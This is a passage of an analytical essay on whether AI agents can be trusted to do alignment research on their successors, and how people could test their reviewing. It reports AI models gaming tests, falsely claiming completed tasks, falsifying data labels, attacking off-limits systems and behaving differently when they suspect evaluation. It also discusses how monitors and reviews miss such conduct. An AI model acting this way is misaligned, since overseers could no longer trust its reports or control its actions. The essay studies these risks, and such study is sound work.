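If a developer has a 3 per cent chance of unknowingly accepting an unsafe successor at each generation, and the generations are independent, the chance of at least one such failure in ten generations is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26 per cent. After 23 generations, a failure would be more likely than not. To keep the total chance over ten generations to 3 per cent, the developer would need a failure rate of about 0.3 per cent per generation.

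Failures will probably not be independent. In an extreme case, all ten assessments depend on one assumption that has a 3 per cent chance of being false, and nothing else can go wrong. The total risk is then 3 per cent, because if the assumption holds for one assessment, it holds for all of them. But a shared assumption is easy to overlook, and a developer that overlooks it will probably underestimate the risk. The developer also cannot assume that nine apparent successes are real, since some may be unnoticed failures.

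The risk may also rise or fall with each step. Carlsmith notes that each move to a new set of dangerous situations is another first try. Getting the first one right is some evidence that the approach works, and it provides a trustworthy and capable AI to help with the next. But later systems are harder to check and can be tested safely in fewer situations.

If the chance of failure starts at 3 per cent and halves with each generation, the chance of at least one failure over ten generations is about 6 per cent. If it instead grows by a quarter each generation, the chance is about 66 per cent. The case for repeated handovers therefore depends more on whether the risk falls or rises than on its exact size at the first step.

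Greenblatt and Stastny of Redwood Research hope that the risk will fall because each generation of AI improves the next. They call the conditions for this a "basin of good deference". The idea extends an older one about corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. A sufficiently corrigible AI would help people make it more corrigible, so small flaws would shrink over time. Greenblatt and Stastny add that the AI must also be competent and wise enough to avoid catastrophic decisions, and must pass on these qualities. The first system would only have to be good enough for its successors to get better.

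They are fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but are unsure how it works and how hard it is to reach. They guess that AI systems given a good start would have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month over outside dangers. This estimate assumes that a system is already in the basin, and getting it there is the hardest part. People could help at first by doing jobs the systems do badly, such as choosing strategy. If no basin exists, people could still hand over other work, but they could not rely on AI systems to keep making the handover safer.

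The main difficulty is that improving a successor is itself hard to supervise. An agent with a mistaken idea of honesty could sincerely try to make its successor honest and still pass the mistake on, perhaps in a stronger form. Greenblatt and Stastny acknowledge that the systems might be unable to tell how trustworthy they or their successors are, and so might put far too much or too little effort into the problem.

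Researchers could look for the basin by starting several chains of agents with known flaws of different sizes, such as slight or severe overconfidence about what their experiments show. Each agent would help train and assess a somewhat more capable successor without being told about the flaw. The researchers would measure the flaw in every generation with tests no agent had seen, and would build other successors for comparison, with the same general training but without the agents' alignment work.

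If the basin exists, flaws below some size should shrink from one generation to the next, and faster than in the comparison group. Larger flaws should persist or grow. The agents' own assessments should also become more accurate, since improvement that the agents can't detect gives a developer little help in deciding when to stop. If scores rose on the tests that the agents used while the hidden flaw stayed the same or got worse, that would be evidence against the basin.

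A convincing experiment would need a chain of several steps, and work for which the agents had no score. Anthropic's trial with Claude Sonnet 5 covered only part of one step, between two models of almost equal capability, and the agents had a score to guide their search. Even a longer experiment would have to use systems weak enough for people to measure the flaw, so researchers would also need to repeat it with increasingly capable starting agents. If the largest flaw that a chain could correct shrank as the starting agents became more capable, success with weaker chains would be a poor reason to trust the next one.

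## Can people tell when the research is wrong?

A developer that lets agents help align their successors will usually want people to review the work. *Automation collapse*, an essay by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, examines what people would have to check for that review to be useful. It treats a safety method as a procedure that turns data into a safe, capable AI system, and it describes four ways to divide the work.

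| Who devises the safety method | What people check |
|---|---|
| People, with AI filling in details | That the details cannot undermine the method |
| AI | How systems trained with the method behave in experiments |
| AI | The experiments, and the AI's reasoning about why the method works |
| AI | Nothing, because they trust the AI to know when it is right |

For example, people can design a scheme and have a language model fill in the details by describing what each neuron in a network does. The essay does not cover handovers, in which people trust the AI completely.

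The essay argues that judging AI-written methods by experiments alone saves people much less work than it appears to. With this approach, agents could try thousands of complicated training methods, and people would keep whichever produced the best-behaved models, without having to understand the methods.

### Why good results still need an argument

Suppose an agent invents a training method, and a model trained with it passes every honesty test the developer has. People could study the method and work out why it should make a model honest, but then they would be checking the agent's reasoning, which they had hoped to avoid. Otherwise they have to rely on the tests, and they need a reason to believe the tests would have caught an unsafe model, whatever the agent did to produce it.

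That belief is about a larger procedure, in which an agent searches for methods, tests reject the bad ones and the developer uses what is left. People designed this procedure, so if they are confident that the whole procedure produces safe systems, they have in effect written a safety method themselves and left AI to fill in the details. This is the "collapse" in the title. An AI-written method that people judge by its results needs the same safety case as a method that people wrote.

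Anthropic's August experiment was a procedure of this kind. Agents searched for training methods, and benchmarks ranked them. To release a model based on its benchmark scores, Anthropic would need an argument that a dangerously deceptive model could not have scored well. The deception scores could not support that argument, because the winning method improved the model much less in the audits than on the benchmarks.

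If a developer argues that its tests only have to withstand an agent that doesn't search very hard for ways around them, it has to show how much searching they can withstand. In Anthropic's April experiment, only extremely tight limits on submissions stopped agents from gaming the score.

The safety case would also have to address several known problems. People may give the same wrong answer however the question is phrased, and an agent could exploit that. An AI may detect that an argument is flawed without being able to show people where. A long series of steps may be unsafe even though each step looks safe. People may also misjudge the individual steps, because models already exceed human knowledge of many subjects.

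A developer that can answer all this may need less automation. Suppose its case depends on agents being able to construct situations that tempt an unsafe model into misbehaving. If they can do that reliably, the developer could replace the open-ended research with one model that rewrites situations until another model misbehaves. A simpler scheme is easier to analyse and secure, and it may work with weaker models, so the developer could use it sooner. A co-author adds in the comments that such a simplification may not always exist but is worth looking for.

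One commenter restated the argument more simply, using "Process X" to mean the whole way of producing a new model. Process X might be a single training run, or a bureaucracy in which one model trains another, a third tests it and a person approves the result. People can learn whether Process X is safe by reading its design or by running it and observing its outputs. Either way, they need an argument that the design or the outputs show it to be safe. That argument is sometimes trivial, but it becomes harder to make when the process is heavily automated.

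Coding benchmarks show how a result can mislead. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* examined how Claude Opus 4.8 solved problems in a benchmark built from real bugs that programmers had already fixed. In 63 per cent of its successful attempts, the model had found the existing fix instead of working one out. The code was correct, so checking only the code would have revealed nothing wrong. But the score was weak evidence of whether the model could fix a new bug, which is what a developer would want to know.

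### What it takes to check the reasoning

To avoid the collapse, the essay proposes that people check the AI's reasoning as well as its results. They would have to decide in advance who will check and what evidence to accept. The research may also need very capable agents, whose reasoning is harder to check.

Reviewers would also have to recognise results that make a model look worse than it is. An agent could repeatedly reword a harmless request until a mostly well-behaved model gave a harmful answer. The final wording might look like something a user would write, even though hardly anyone would. Reviewers need to know how the agent found that wording to decide how much the answer counts against the model. When a commenter asked why a natural-sounding request would not be fair evidence, an author replied that the weakness would be real but would be little evidence that the model intended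 harm.

Another commenter could not see why checking the reasoning does not collapse in the same way, and the Process X restatement supports this doubt. If people approve a model because they found an AI's argument convincing, they need a prior reason to think only good arguments convince them. They may not have one if the argument is unlike any they have judged before.

The doubt seems right, but checking the reasoning can still help. The doubt means that a developer has to establish how reliable its reviewers are on arguments of this kind. That question is narrower than whether a new AI system is safe, and experiments can partly answer it.

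Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) illustrates how much reasoning reviewers would have to evaluate. Its assessment of the risk from misaligned models makes eight main claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed. This claim rests partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models. A reviewer could confirm every experiment behind it and still have to decide whether those earlier models are a good guide to the current ones. The report's stated limitations include the possibility of sudden changes as models grow. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, and readers have to decide how much weight to give it.

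### Why agents' errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers also make mistakes that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with agents, partly because many copies of one model may share the same error.

Developers train agents partly on human approval, so agents learn to avoid the errors that people notice. Suppose an agent's papers contain 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. They catch 74 errors and miss 26. If training then removes each type of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, the next batch of papers has 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones, of which reviewers catch 9 and miss 17. The research has improved, and fewer errors get past the reviewers. But a developer that still believed its reviewers caught 74 per cent of errors would estimate, from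 the 9 they caught, that they had missed only about 3.

The result would be worse if training also taught the agent to make its mistakes more persuasive. A recent case shows how persuasive a false report can be, although nobody has shown that training for approval caused it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes an automatic grader that marked some of Claude Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. After skimming the model's explanations, peralice assumed that the grader had bugs. But the explanations gave slightly different numbers from the ones in the code, and the difference materially changed what the code did.

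Agents may also make mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent that writes a test for scheming might save it in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. This is easy to fix once someone notices it. Models can also sometimes tell who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model might recognise a test from its writing style, which human reviewers would probably not check.

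The volume of work also makes it hard to check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which Astra carried out the next step of 54,218 past coding tasks and an AI monitor graded what it did. At ten minutes per task, one person would need more than four years of full-time work to read all the runs. The monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour. People can easily check the flagged runs, but they cannot read all the others to find what the monitor missed. If it missed serious misbehaviour in one run in a thousand, it would have missed about 54 cases, more than it flagged. A random sample of 500 unflagged runs would have a 61 per cent chance of including none of them.

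People also become less likely to catch mistakes when they have to review a lot of work quickly. A developer could ask an agent to pick out the few studies that matter most, but it would have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could instead periodically write a small set of new studies that capture what a large body of research has found, which would leave people much less to read. A set would score well if another agent could use it to predict the conclusions of the original research. It could therefore score well even if those conclusions were wrong.

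Finally, people may be unable to understand an argument at all, because it uses concepts they do not have or depends on patterns in more data than anyone could study. An agent that has examined a million training runs might predict that a new model will stay honest, but be unable to explain why except by pointing to thousands of similar runs. People could check the agent's record on past models, but for a new kind of system they would have no record to check and no reasoning to follow. Agents' work has not generally reached this point. Wen and colleagues, for example, could follow even the method they found strange.

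All these errors would do more damage if agents also designed the measures that other agents optimise. Wen and colleagues gave their agents a score that people had devised, called performance gap recovered. If an agent devised such a score and reviewers missed a flaw in it, the flaw would affect every later study that used the score.

### How often agents cheat or misreport their work

Researchers can measure cheating by giving an agent a task that it cannot complete honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) does this by changing existing programming problems so that the tests contradict the written instructions. For instance, the instructions might require a list in ascending order while the test accepts only descending order. An agent can pass only by violating the instructions, so the pass rate measures how often it cheats.

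On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29 per cent of samples, according to spring 2026 figures cited by Bowkis and colleagues. Telling a model not to cheat helps only partly. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of an Anthropic system card from April, this instruction reduced Claude Mythos Preview's cheating on impossible problems from 37.5 to 20 per cent.

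Newer models do much better on many tests of this kind. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures on how honestly models summarise their coding work. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* and the model's system card both compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests differ, so only results in the same row of the table are comparable.

| What the model did wrong | Earlier model | Later model | Source |
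|---|---|---|---|
| Summarised its coding work dishonestly | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% | Claude Fable 5: 4.6% | Digital Applied |
| Made misleading claims about its own capabilities | GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.2% | GPT-6 Astra: 4.2% | OpenAI |
| Attacked an off-limits system during a very hard or impossible hacking task | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48–60%, depending on the version of the test | GPT-6 Astra: 0% | OpenAI |
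| Falsified data labels in a simulated research task | GPT-5.6 Sol: 36% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.17% | OpenAI |
| Cheated on tasks that offered a tempting shortcut | Claude Opus 5.5: about 30% | Claude Fable 5.2: about 10% | peralice |

Researchers chose most of these tasks to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower. Even a low rate matters when an assessment draws on many studies. If an agent summarised 4.6 per cent of its studies dishonestly, an assessment based on 200 of them would include about nine dishonest summaries. If it falsified data in only 0.17 per cent, independently each time, the chance that at least one of the 200 contained false data would still be about 29 per cent.

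The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because newer models more often recognise tests. On one task, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. After only a couple of days of testing, peralice tentatively thinks that Fable 5.2 still lies and overclaims about as often as Opus 5.5.

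Apollo Research, the outside evaluator that ran the data-label test, is similarly cautious and does not regard the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. Apollo had only three days for the tests. In 41 to 51 per cent of its samples, depending on how long Astra could think, the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation.

A second outside evaluation found behaviour that the hacking test in the table had missed. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which previous attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be available by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge, for example by trying to slip malicious code into someone else's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that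 the environment was simulated, so it is unclear what it would do in a real one. Still, a developer that had seen only the 0 per cent result in the table would have been too confident.

Anthropic's own audits have the same difficulty. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that awareness of being tested seemed to shape a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed behaviour. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell how far or in which direction to adjust the audit results.

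These tests all depend on someone being able to recognise a false report by comparing a summary with the code, or a label with the data. When an agent reports that its experiments show that a future model is safe, nobody has anything equivalent to check the report against.

### Why the usual way of correcting errors may come too late

Science can correct mistakes that reviewers miss, because other researchers build on a result and, if it is wrong, their own experiments eventually conflict with it. Michelson and Morley's experiment cast doubt on the theory of the aether in 1887, and physicists abandoned the theory after Einstein published special relativity in 1905. This process works well in physics, where researchers can test most hypotheses, and less well in psychology, where hypotheses are hard to confirm with much confidence. Bowkis and colleagues add that a field does not necessarily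 become more reliable over time. At any given moment, most of what alignment researchers believe could be right or wrong, and they might be unable to tell which.

Alignment researchers correct survivable mistakes by iteration. Anthropic found that its chat training had not prepared Claude 4 models for using tools, and changed the training. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company also raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", but only after disclosures about incidents. If a catastrophe is the first clear sign that an assessment was wrong, nobody will be able to use it to improve the next assessment.

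Even when the first sign of a mistake is less serious, the time it takes to recognize the mistake is a problem. Eighteen years passed between Michelson and Morley's experiment and Einstein's theory. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. At that pace, a mistake in how a developer assesses its models could affect many releases before researchers noticed it. Each of those models might also have helped produce the evidence used to assess the next.

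Some research is hard to check at first but easier later. For example, an agent could forecast how a model will behave in next month's tests, and a developer could score many such forecasts against the results to see how good the agent's judgement is. A developer can also rely on new research in minor ways first, so that mistakes show up where they do little harm. Neither approach shows how a model would behave with real power that it has never had. Even after years of waiting, the developer would have to give the model that power to find out.

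### How much easier is checking than producing?

The main reply to this is Leike's point that good work is often easier to recognise than to produce. Mathematics provides the best support. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which means rewriting it so that a program can check every step. People can then accept a proof they have not followed themselves, if they trust the program and agree that the formal statement expresses the theorem. AI can therefore reduce the effort of checking research as well as the effort of doing it.

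Nobody knows how to write "this model is safe" as a statement that a program could check. People can formalise parts of the question, such as whether a piece of code does what its author intended, but they still have to judge what those parts imply about the model's safety.

In alignment research, Wen and colleagues could check their agents' ideas quickly, which is a good reason to expect that people can keep up with agents that invent training methods. But a program had already scored those ideas, so the researchers didn't have to find out whether a method worked, only why it did.

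Recognising a good idea is also easier than ruling out a serious omission. People need only one convincing demonstration to see that a training method is useful, but to accept a safety assessment they have to conclude that it leaves out nothing important. One of the eight claims in Anthropic's August risk assessment is that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. A reviewer can examine every danger the assessment lists, but can find a missing one only by thinking of it, which may be as hard as writing the list was.

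Alignment researchers will have help with this problem, because companies that use AI for medicine, law or engineering also need to know when its work is wrong and will pay for better ways to check it. The fall in dishonest coding summaries suggests how much developers can reduce a fault once they can measure it and customers care about it. Most of these companies eventually find out whether the work was good, for example when a drug fails its trial or a bridge design fails inspection. Tools that developers refine on such errors should help with much of alignment research, including its code, statistics and experimental design. But businesses have less reason to pay for tools that judge questions no later event will settle, and these include the most important questions in a safety assessment.

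Researchers are also working on ways to make hard judgements easier. In one, called debate, two AI systems argue over a claim until a person can settle the dispute by judging a single step. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing versions would work for a whole safety assessment, partly because some of the smaller questions still need expert judgement. For example, experts might have to judge how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next real model, and they could disagree about that as much as they do about the whole assessment. Breaking up the work still helps if each smaller question is easier to judge correctly than the original. Nobody yet knows how often that is true in alignment research, but developers can begin to find out by planting errors in research and counting how many reviewers catch with and without these methods.

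## Which tests could be run first?

In a known-answer test, the testers know the right answer to a problem and the tested party does not. One example is planting errors in research and counting how many reviewers catch. Researchers have proposed several other tests relevant to automated alignment, and a developer could begin most of them with today's agents.

| Test | Who must not know what | What testers measure | Has anyone run it? |
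|---|---|---|---|
| Finished research | The agent does not know how the project turned out | Whether it reaches the conclusion or continues the project well | Yes, mostly outside alignment |
| Sandwiching | Non-experts do not know what experts would answer | How close non-experts with AI help come to experts | Yes, on exam questions and similar tasks |
| Planted flaws | Reviewers do not know what testers have altered | Flaws found and false alarms | Yes, on papers and on models |
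| Back-testing | Whoever writes the safety assessment does not know what people later learned about the model | How accurate the assessment was | In part |
| Related forecasts | The agent does not know the outcomes | Whether its probabilities fit together and match events | Yes, on stock prices |
| Trial handover | The agent does not know which parts of its work people will check | How good its work is when it has little supervision | Mostly proposals |

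Checking whether reviewers catch flaws planted in papers is probably the best first test. It requires existing papers, someone to insert the errors and a few weeks of reviewers' time, and if the reviewers did badly, the developer would immediately know not to rely on them. A trial handover should come last because it is expensive and carries some of the risks of a real one.

### Finished research the agent has not seen

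Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on research that people completed after the agents' training data ends. In the simple version, an agent gets the question and the planned experiments and predicts the conclusion. In the harder version, it gets a project's code, drafts and meeting notes up to some date and continues the work. Human researchers do the same for comparison, and the graders should not know which continuations came from agents.

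Attempts at the simple version have had mixed results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a system built on a language model beat human experts at predicting which AI research ideas would work, including unpublished ones. Its developers could not rule out that it relied on superficial cues. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) is mainly about whether human and AI reviewers notice planted flaws, but it also includes a test in which ten leading models and human researchers predicted the results of six AI safety experiments. The models were often wrong, but so were the humans, who included the person running each experiment. Without the human scores, testers might have attributed the models' errors to poor judgement rather than to the experiments being hard to predict.

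Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) came close to the harder version in *ARE-bench*. They collected records of researchers working with agents on their own projects and restored each project's files to their state just before a real request, including outdated drafts and failed attempts. An agent then had to carry out the request while respecting the researcher's earlier decisions. They graded the work against a hidden checklist that allowed any valid solution. The best of seven models, GPT-6.1-Sol, met every requirement in 66.2 per cent of the 75 tasks.

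Three of the weaker models each passed about 69 per cent of tasks when the checklist covered only the request and general good practice, but between 28 and 40 per cent when it also covered earlier decisions and the existing files. In one task, an agent had to repair a training program that had stopped working. Two attempts got it running again, and anyone who checked only that it ran would have accepted both, but one had changed parts of the method that the project's reference paper required.

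These tasks do not test whether an agent can choose a direction, because the researchers had already decided what to do next. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave agents more freedom, asking them to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers in directions the original authors had proposed. The resulting papers were unreliable and incomplete, and giving the agents more time did not necessarily help. The agents checked their own work too leniently, rarely went back after a wrong turn, and narrowed the task without being asked.

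Testers would need logs from many finished alignment projects. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (2026) describes a way to get them by using the saved history of a project's code to reconstruct how the project developed. These histories record changes to methods and experiments that the final papers leave out, although they would not include what people said in meetings.

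An agent that has already read the answer can pass a test without using any judgement, and asking it whether it recognises a paper is a poor check. In the July test that asked models to guess the hidden experiments in alignment papers, two older models reported recognising a paper that came out after their training data ended. A better check would be to give the model only the title and authors, ask what the paper found, and compare its answers with guesses from a model that could not have seen it. Testers could also use older models, because more finished research came out after their training data ended, but these models are weaker researchers. Greenblatt and Stastny of Redwood Research suggest using unpublished work. MIRI and the Center on Long-Term Risk, another research group, both have unpublished work that may resemble the conceptual research that is hardest to check.

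An agent that passed would have shown that it can reach the conclusions good researchers reached, on problems people could solve. It could still share their mistakes. If testers had used the physics of 1880 as their answer key, an agent would have lost marks for doubting the aether. Testers can reduce this problem by choosing projects whose conclusions later work has confirmed, but those will tend to be the projects whose conclusions were easiest to check.

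### Experts grade what non-experts accept

In 2021, the language model GPT-3 had been trained on far more medical text than most people ever read, but it tended to imitate a random internet user instead of giving the best advice it could. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra proposed using such situations to practise supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. People without medical training would try to get good medical advice from the model, and doctors would judge whether they had succeeded. This method became known as sandwiching because the model's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'.

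*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sets out the procedure in detail. The non-experts may question the model or retrain it as they like, but they get no help from experts, including books the experts have written. Once the non-experts are convinced that the model is doing the task well, they stop, and the experts grade the result by comparing it with what a model achieves under the experts' own supervision. The researchers can then improve the method and start again. The aim is a method that works on the first attempt without expert feedback, since nobody will be able to provide that feedback for a system that exceeds every expert.

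Bowman and colleagues' own experiment was simpler. Participants could only chat with the model, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. Some participants answered specialised exam questions. Others had five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words, too little time to read it. With the model's help, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without help. Each group had only five people, and the researchers excluded one from each for doing too well unaided to count as a non-expert.

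*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed these data and found a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. Participants were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the model. They may have done well just by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the model does not, so it will help less as models improve.

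Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies in which participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. In the first, 192 people answered hard two-choice questions on which the model, a version of GPT-4, was right 75 per cent of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In the second study, people researched the model's answers online, and half also received the model's guidance on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even when these were wrong.

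People who always accept the model's answer are right as often as the model, so a useful method has to do better than that. Suppose the model is right with probability *c* on two-choice questions, and people overrule a share *x* of its wrong answers and a share *y* of its right ones. They do better than the model only if

*x* > *y* × *c* / (1 − *c*)

When a model is right 75 per cent of the time, reviewers who overrule 5 per cent of its right answers must catch more than 15 per cent of its wrong ones to raise accuracy. When the model is right 95 per cent of the time, they must catch more than 95 per cent. Human checking can therefore lower accuracy even when people are fairly good at spotting mistakes. A developer may still reasonably prefer reviewers who overrule too often if accepting an unsafe system is much worse than delaying a safe one.

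Researchers have since extended the design beyond exam questions. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) has people with little knowledge of software development guide a model in writing the requirements for a piece of software, and measures how well the document reflects what they wanted. In an alignment version, programmers with no training in interpretability (the study of how models work internally) might use agents to review interpretability papers, and specialists would grade the reviews. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having non-experts work with agents on recently solved research problems, in teams with different structures, to find out which structure produces the most correct results.

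If non-experts came close to the experts on many such tasks, a developer would have some reason to trust the same method on tasks just beyond the experts' ability. But the grading works only where the experts are right. One commenter on Cotra's post pointed out that people largely agree on how to judge medical advice but disagree on questions raised by building AI that does good things. An overall safety assessment is more like the second case, because it depends on questions that experts disagree about.

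### Altered papers and models

*Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes giving AI safety researchers faulty research or a faulty model without telling them, to see whether they notice. If they miss fairly simple flaws, a developer should not expect them to find complicated ones. The author, who is no longer working seriously on the design, writes that it mostly does not work in its current form but thinks something similar might.

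The closest earlier experiment was the auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit the quirks of reward models, the programs that score an AI's answers during training. One such quirk was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

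This is good evidence that people can find a hidden objective if they have enough access. But anyone who joins an auditing game expects something to be wrong, and will probably look harder than someone reviewing routine work. Auditing a single model also cannot show how often auditors would raise false alarms about sound models.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made the exercise repeatable with 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and does not admit to it when asked. An AI agent audits the models, and its success varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples, and more thorough training against confessing made models harder to audit. The detection rate in such a test therefore depends partly on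 how the tested models were trained, as well as on the auditor.

Tests with errors planted in papers lead to the same conclusion. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer found 71, and all the reviewers together found 93. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a test on 115 other papers with one error each, in which the best system found 27 per cent of the errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. On the machine-learning papers, a version of GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 81 per cent, while two systems trained specifically to review papers found less than 3 per cent.

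In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted a statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took, and no reviewer asked whether they had left any out. Reviewers of safety assessments face the same difficulty with dangers that nobody has listed. Litvak's first set of errors was too easy to show differences between the systems, and deleting text made the test hard enough.

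### A worked design with 40 papers

Suppose a developer wants to test how well its staff can review alignment research by agents. Testers collect 40 papers that agents have written, and experts rerun the main experiments and check the conclusions. The testers then make flawed versions of 20 papers, with one error in each. Every reviewer gets all 40 papers, ten of them in flawed versions. One group of reviewers gets the first ten flawed versions and a second group gets the other ten, so the testers can compare how people judge the sound and flawed versions of the same paper. Half the reviewers in each group work with AI assistance.

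Each error should undermine the paper's main conclusion. *FLAWS* (2025) explains how to use a language model to produce conceptual errors that fit the surrounding text and that a reader could detect from the paper alone. For example, if a paper reports that a new training method makes a model more honest, testers could delete the explanation of how the researchers excluded answers in which the model recognised the test, or extend the conclusion to all models when the experiment used only one. About half the errors should be omissions. The errors should also range from subtle to obvious, as in Zubeldia and colleagues' test, to show the point at which reviewers start to miss them.

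The reviewers agree in advance that some of the papers they review over the next few months may contain planted errors, but they do not know when the errors will appear, how many there are or which papers contain them. The testers mix the 40 papers into the reviewers' ordinary work. Whoever scores the reviews knows what the errors are but not which reviewers had AI assistance.

The testers report two figures for each reviewer:

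- Detection rate = planted errors that the reviewer identified / 10
- False-alarm rate = sound papers that the reviewer rejected / 30

A reviewer who rejects a flawed paper for an unrelated reason has not detected the error. If a reviewer finds a mistake that the experts missed, the testers stop counting that paper as sound. Litvak did not check whether the reviewers' other complaints were justified, so the test has no false-alarm rate. Zubeldia and colleagues checked for false alarms using an unaltered copy of every paper, and found rates below 10 per cent for most systems.

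Both figures are necessary because a reviewer who rejects everything detects every error. Suppose a reviewer identifies seven of the ten errors, accepts the other three flawed papers, and rejects three of the 30 sound ones. The detection rate is 70 per cent and the false-alarm rate 10 per cent. What these rates would mean in practice depends on how many of the agents' real papers are flawed:

| Share of real papers that are flawed | Share of accepted papers that are flawed | Share of rejected papers that are sound |
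|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7% | 73% |
| 25% | 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

The testers chose to plant errors in a quarter of the papers, so the test does not show which row applies. A developer would have to estimate that separately, for instance by having experts closely examine a random sample of the agents' papers.

The testers can also add a step closer to the real decision, in which reviewers use the evidence from a set of papers to estimate the probability that a model is honest. Ten of these papers rely on the same faulty dataset. The testers then reveal the fault in one paper and ask for the probability again. If it hardly changes, the reviewers have missed that the fault also undermines the other nine papers.

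Good results would be evidence that these reviewers catch errors of these kinds. Ten errors per reviewer are too few to estimate precisely how often they catch them, and testers can plant only errors they understand. The mistakes that training leaves in agents' work may be harder to find. Testers could partly correct for this by including real agent mistakes that someone later discovered, but they would still have no examples of mistakes that nobody has discovered.

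### Back-testing an assessment on a later model

A developer could also repeat a decision whose outcome is already known. It would run the whole automated alignment protocol with an older model as the research agent and that model's successor as the target. It would then freeze the resulting safety assessment and compare it with what people have since learned about the successor.

GPT-6 Astra, for instance, attacked no off-limits systems in OpenAI's hacking test but attacked outside targets in 12 per cent of runs of the UK AI Security Institute's test. In a back-test, testers could give Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, only the results of OpenAI's tests and a description of the institute's test, then ask it to estimate the probability that Astra attacks outside targets in more than 1 per cent of runs. They could grade its answer with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated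 probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), where lower is better. Because Astra did exceed 1 per cent, an answer of 5 per cent would score (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90, and one of 40 per cent would score 0.36. Testers could use the average over many such questions to judge how much to trust the agent's assessments.

The hardest part of the back-test is keeping hindsight out. The agent's training data must end before anyone published the later findings, and the agent must have no internet access. The people who design the back-test know what happened, so they could steer the agent towards the right questions without meaning to. They should therefore write one set of instructions and use it unchanged for several pairs of models, including pairs whose later history they have not looked up.

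Chen and colleagues tried part of this by having Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, but Sonnet 5 wrote no assessment that anyone could check against later events.

Developers could keep hindsight out of an assessment by recording it before each new release, leaving it unchanged, and scoring it some months later. At the recent pace of releases, Anthropic could collect several scored assessments within a year.

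Good scores over several generations would support trusting the agents' assessments of the next model, provided that model is not a much bigger change from its predecessor than earlier models were. But no past model has caused a catastrophe, so an agent that always predicted "no catastrophe" would have a perfect record. The test is therefore informative only about smaller failures that some models had and others did not. Even then, predictions can be checked only against the failures people have found so far, so an agent that correctly predicted an undiscovered failure would be marked wrong.

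### Forecasts of events that depend on each other

Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking agents to forecast sets of related events, to test whether they can combine evidence that shares a hidden assumption.

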